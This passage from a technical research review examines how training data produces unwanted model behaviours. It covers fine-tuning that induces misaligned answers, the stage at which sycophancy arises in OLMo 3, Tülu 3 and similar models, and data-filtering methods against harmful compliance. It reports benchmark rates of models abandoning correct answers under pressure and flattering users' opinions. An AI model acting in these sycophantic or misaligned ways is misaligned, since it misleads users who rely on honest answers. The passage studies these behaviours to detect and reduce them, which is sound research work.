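Fine-tuning a model on a feature's top 1,000 documents made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases, but it did not reliably cause misalignment. Vetter and colleagues first turned the documents into question-and-answer pairs, keeping the original wording as far as possible. Of the models trained on these pairs, the most misaligned gave 4.58% misaligned answers and 32.08% incoherent ones. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new pairs inspired by the same documents, training on them raised misalignment in Gemma 3 27B to 10.42%, with 9.58% of answers incoherent.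 New pairs inspired by random documents led to 3.96% misaligned answers.

Both the content of the documents and the form in which they are presented to the model therefore matter. A score based on a feature's activation doesn't account for form, so a document can rank near the top and still have little effect on the model's behaviour. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the synthetic pairs link the model's role as an assistant to a persona it already has.

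### When sycophancy arises in training

Tracing a behaviour to its training data also requires searching the right stage of training. Many researchers blame sycophancy on preference training, because raters tend to reward agreeable answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation in three small open models, SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, using three benchmarks at each training stage. These stages included supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which comes before preference training and teaches a model from example answers. The table shows the results for OLMo 3.

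| Behaviour | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer under pressure | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the SFT model scored at least 92% as high as it did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average. In OLMo 3, agreement with opinions rose most during a final stage of reinforcement learning, after preference training.

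The 92% figure understates what preference training adds because it compares scores rather than gains, and the base models already score high. In Tülu 3, agreement with opinions rose from 72.1% to 84.8% during SFT and to 92.0% during preference training. The SFT model's score was 92% of the later one, but preference training accounted for 7.2 of the 19.9 points gained, more than a third.

Yang and colleagues then projected samples of each stage's data onto a sycophancy direction. SFT examples and preference data had similar average scores, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were SFT datasets. They don't treat these projections as proof of cause. The highest-scoring texts often contained words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the direction may partly measure a cheerful tone. Preference training also uses the difference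 between two answers, and in all three families the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports a large rise in sycophancy during the preference training of OLMo 3. In its test, the model answers a multiple-choice question, then the user says the answer is wrong and the model should admit the mistake. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because their questions and forms of pressure differ. But a researcher would search different data depending on which test they used.

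Searching the preference data helped little. A judge model labelled fewer than 1% of the pairs as sycophantic, and in those pairs the sycophantic answer was more often the rejected one than the preferred one. Removing 30,000 pairs ranked by a sycophancy direction reduced the behaviour only slightly. The tokens that activated the direction most were mainly formatting and sentence boundaries.

The sycophancy probably arises because most preferred answers came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and most rejected ones from a small one, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model is over ten times as sycophantic, and training on the contrast may pass on its traits even when no individual answer is sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophancy rises steadily with the number of randomly chosen pairs. About 75,000 pairs produce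 the full effect, so randomly discarding over 70% of the dataset would not reduce it. If this explanation is right, the sycophancy cannot be traced to a short list of examples.

Some subsets are still more effective than others. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) uses a score that compares a model with and without a system prompt s describing the trait:

score = [log p(y⁺ | x, s) − log p(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)]

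Here y⁺ is the preferred answer to x and y⁻ the rejected one. If the preferred answer leads by 0.5 normally and by 2 when the model is told to be sycophantic, the pair scores 1.5. The selected pairs look unrelated to sycophancy, but training on them made models more sycophantic than training on random pairs. The selected pairs can produce the behaviour, but the remaining data might produce it without them, much like a circuit with high faithfulness and low necessity.

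Models trained on human ratings may acquire sycophancy differently. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that the answers people prefer are somewhat more validating on average than the ones they reject, though many pairs are tied, and that the largest differences often occur where agreement is appropriate. Removing the most agreeable answers from such data would therefore remove many answers where agreement was appropriate.

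Fel and colleagues had more success by changing the training itself, adding a penalty whenever the model's preference for one answer over the other depended on the sycophancy direction. This kept sycophancy near its level before preference training and preserved nearly all the benchmark gains. When data was removed instead, each reduction in sycophancy came with a loss of some of those gains, much as it would with a lower learning rate.

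### If the behaviour has a compact circuit

Kowal and colleagues compared two kinds of target for tracing, directions and single answers, and suggest extending this to circuits in future work. How much a circuit would add depends on how the behaviour works.

If refusal has a compact circuit that acts through one direction, as the 699-edge circuit in Qwen2.5-7B suggests, Concept Influence should rank the training data well. The projection onto that direction adds up the contributions of every component that writes to it, including undiscovered backups. A training example that only shifts some of the contribution from one head to another would therefore score near zero. However, the score doesn't show which part of the circuit an example changed.

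The choice of layer also limits what Concept Influence can detect. The activation at layer 15 doesn't depend on the weights of later layers, so the method misses the effect of training examples that make those layers ignore the direction. Something like this may have happened in Mistral-7B, whose error signal remained after Pandey's training against sycophancy. Measuring influence on that signal would have been little help in identifying which training pairs reduced the behaviour.

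SMDA measures the output, so it registers changes in later layers, but only to the extent that they vary with the 75 features. The circuit may depend on other features. Xiao and Aranguri's method compares answers in one fixed model, so it requires no assumption about which weights change. For the same reason, it can give a high score to a pair the model has already learned, even though further training on that pair would barely alter the circuit.

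### If the direction carries only part of the effect

In Qwen2.5-7B, the response direction for sycophancy accounted for 29.7% of the effect of an instruction to be sycophantic. A method that traces only this direction can therefore give misleading results, as the invented examples below show.

| Training example | Change through the direction | Change through other routes | Total change in agreement |
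|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| B | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| C | +1 | +5 | +6 |

Ranking by the direction puts A first and C last, the reverse of their order by real effect. The direction would still give the correct ranking, despite explaining less than a third of the behaviour, if training usually changed the other routes in proportion to it. A fuller circuit would identify the other routes, so the researcher could trace them as well.

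Ordinary influence functions cover every route to the answer because they trace the answer itself, but they favour examples with similar wording. SMDA's ΔY also covers every route, but only for the words "I can't". The projection scores, which take little compute, have a further weakness, because a direction that controls a behaviour well can still be poor at identifying the relevant training data. Fel and colleagues found this with their sycophancy direction, which worked as a training penalty but failed as a data filter.

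### If the label covers several mechanisms

Suppose a model gives in both to users who propose an answer and to users who only express doubt, and that these two behaviours have perpendicular directions u₁ and u₂. If 90% of the researcher's examples are of the first kind, the averaged vector is 0.9u₁ + 0.1u₂. Its cosine similarity is 0.99 with training examples that teach the first behaviour and 0.11 with those that teach the second. Removing the top-ranked examples would leave the second behaviour almost unchanged, but the removal would still appear to work when tested on the same mixture of prompts.

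SMDA has a similar problem because it gives each feature one weight. One of its features responds to conspiracy theories in harmful prompts and to email subject lines in harmless ones, and a single weight can't be right for both.

Keeping the vectors separate worked less well than averaging them in Xiao and Aranguri's test, although in principle it should help. Removing the 30,000 pairs ranked highest by the separate vectors left 4.52% of answers harmful, compared with 2.86% when the average vector ranked them. The behaviour they studied may have had only one mechanism, or the highest of 150 similarities may be a noisier measure than the average.

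Circuit research is most useful to data attribution in this case. The head experiments in Llama-3.1-8B separated these two kinds of pressure, which is a good reason to compute a separate ranking for each. A researcher could also discover the split from behaviour alone, but only if they thought to test both kinds of pressure after each retraining.

### What retraining can't tell

Retraining can test any ranking, however it was made, even when no circuit is known, so the OLMo 2 experiments are better evidence than any of the scores. But they test examples in sets rather than individually. With the toxicity ratings, removing 3,000 pairs worked as well as removing 30,000, so most of the larger set was probably harmless. The 2.86% of harmful answers that remained in the best case might come from pairs the ranking missed or from a diffuse effect of the whole dataset.

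The test also covers only the prompts the researcher includes and the stage of training they repeat. Xiao and Aranguri studied one behaviour because every test required a new run of preference training, and few developers release the data and checkpoints needed for such tests.

A lower rate of harmful answers doesn't show what changed inside the model. Adding Xiao and Aranguri's vector to OLMo 2 before it was trained on the 378,341 preference pairs produced compliance in 29% of cases, so the computation that turns this vector into a harmful answer must already have existed. The mislabelled pairs made the model use that computation. Removing them probably leaves it in place, and later training or an unusual prompt could activate it again.
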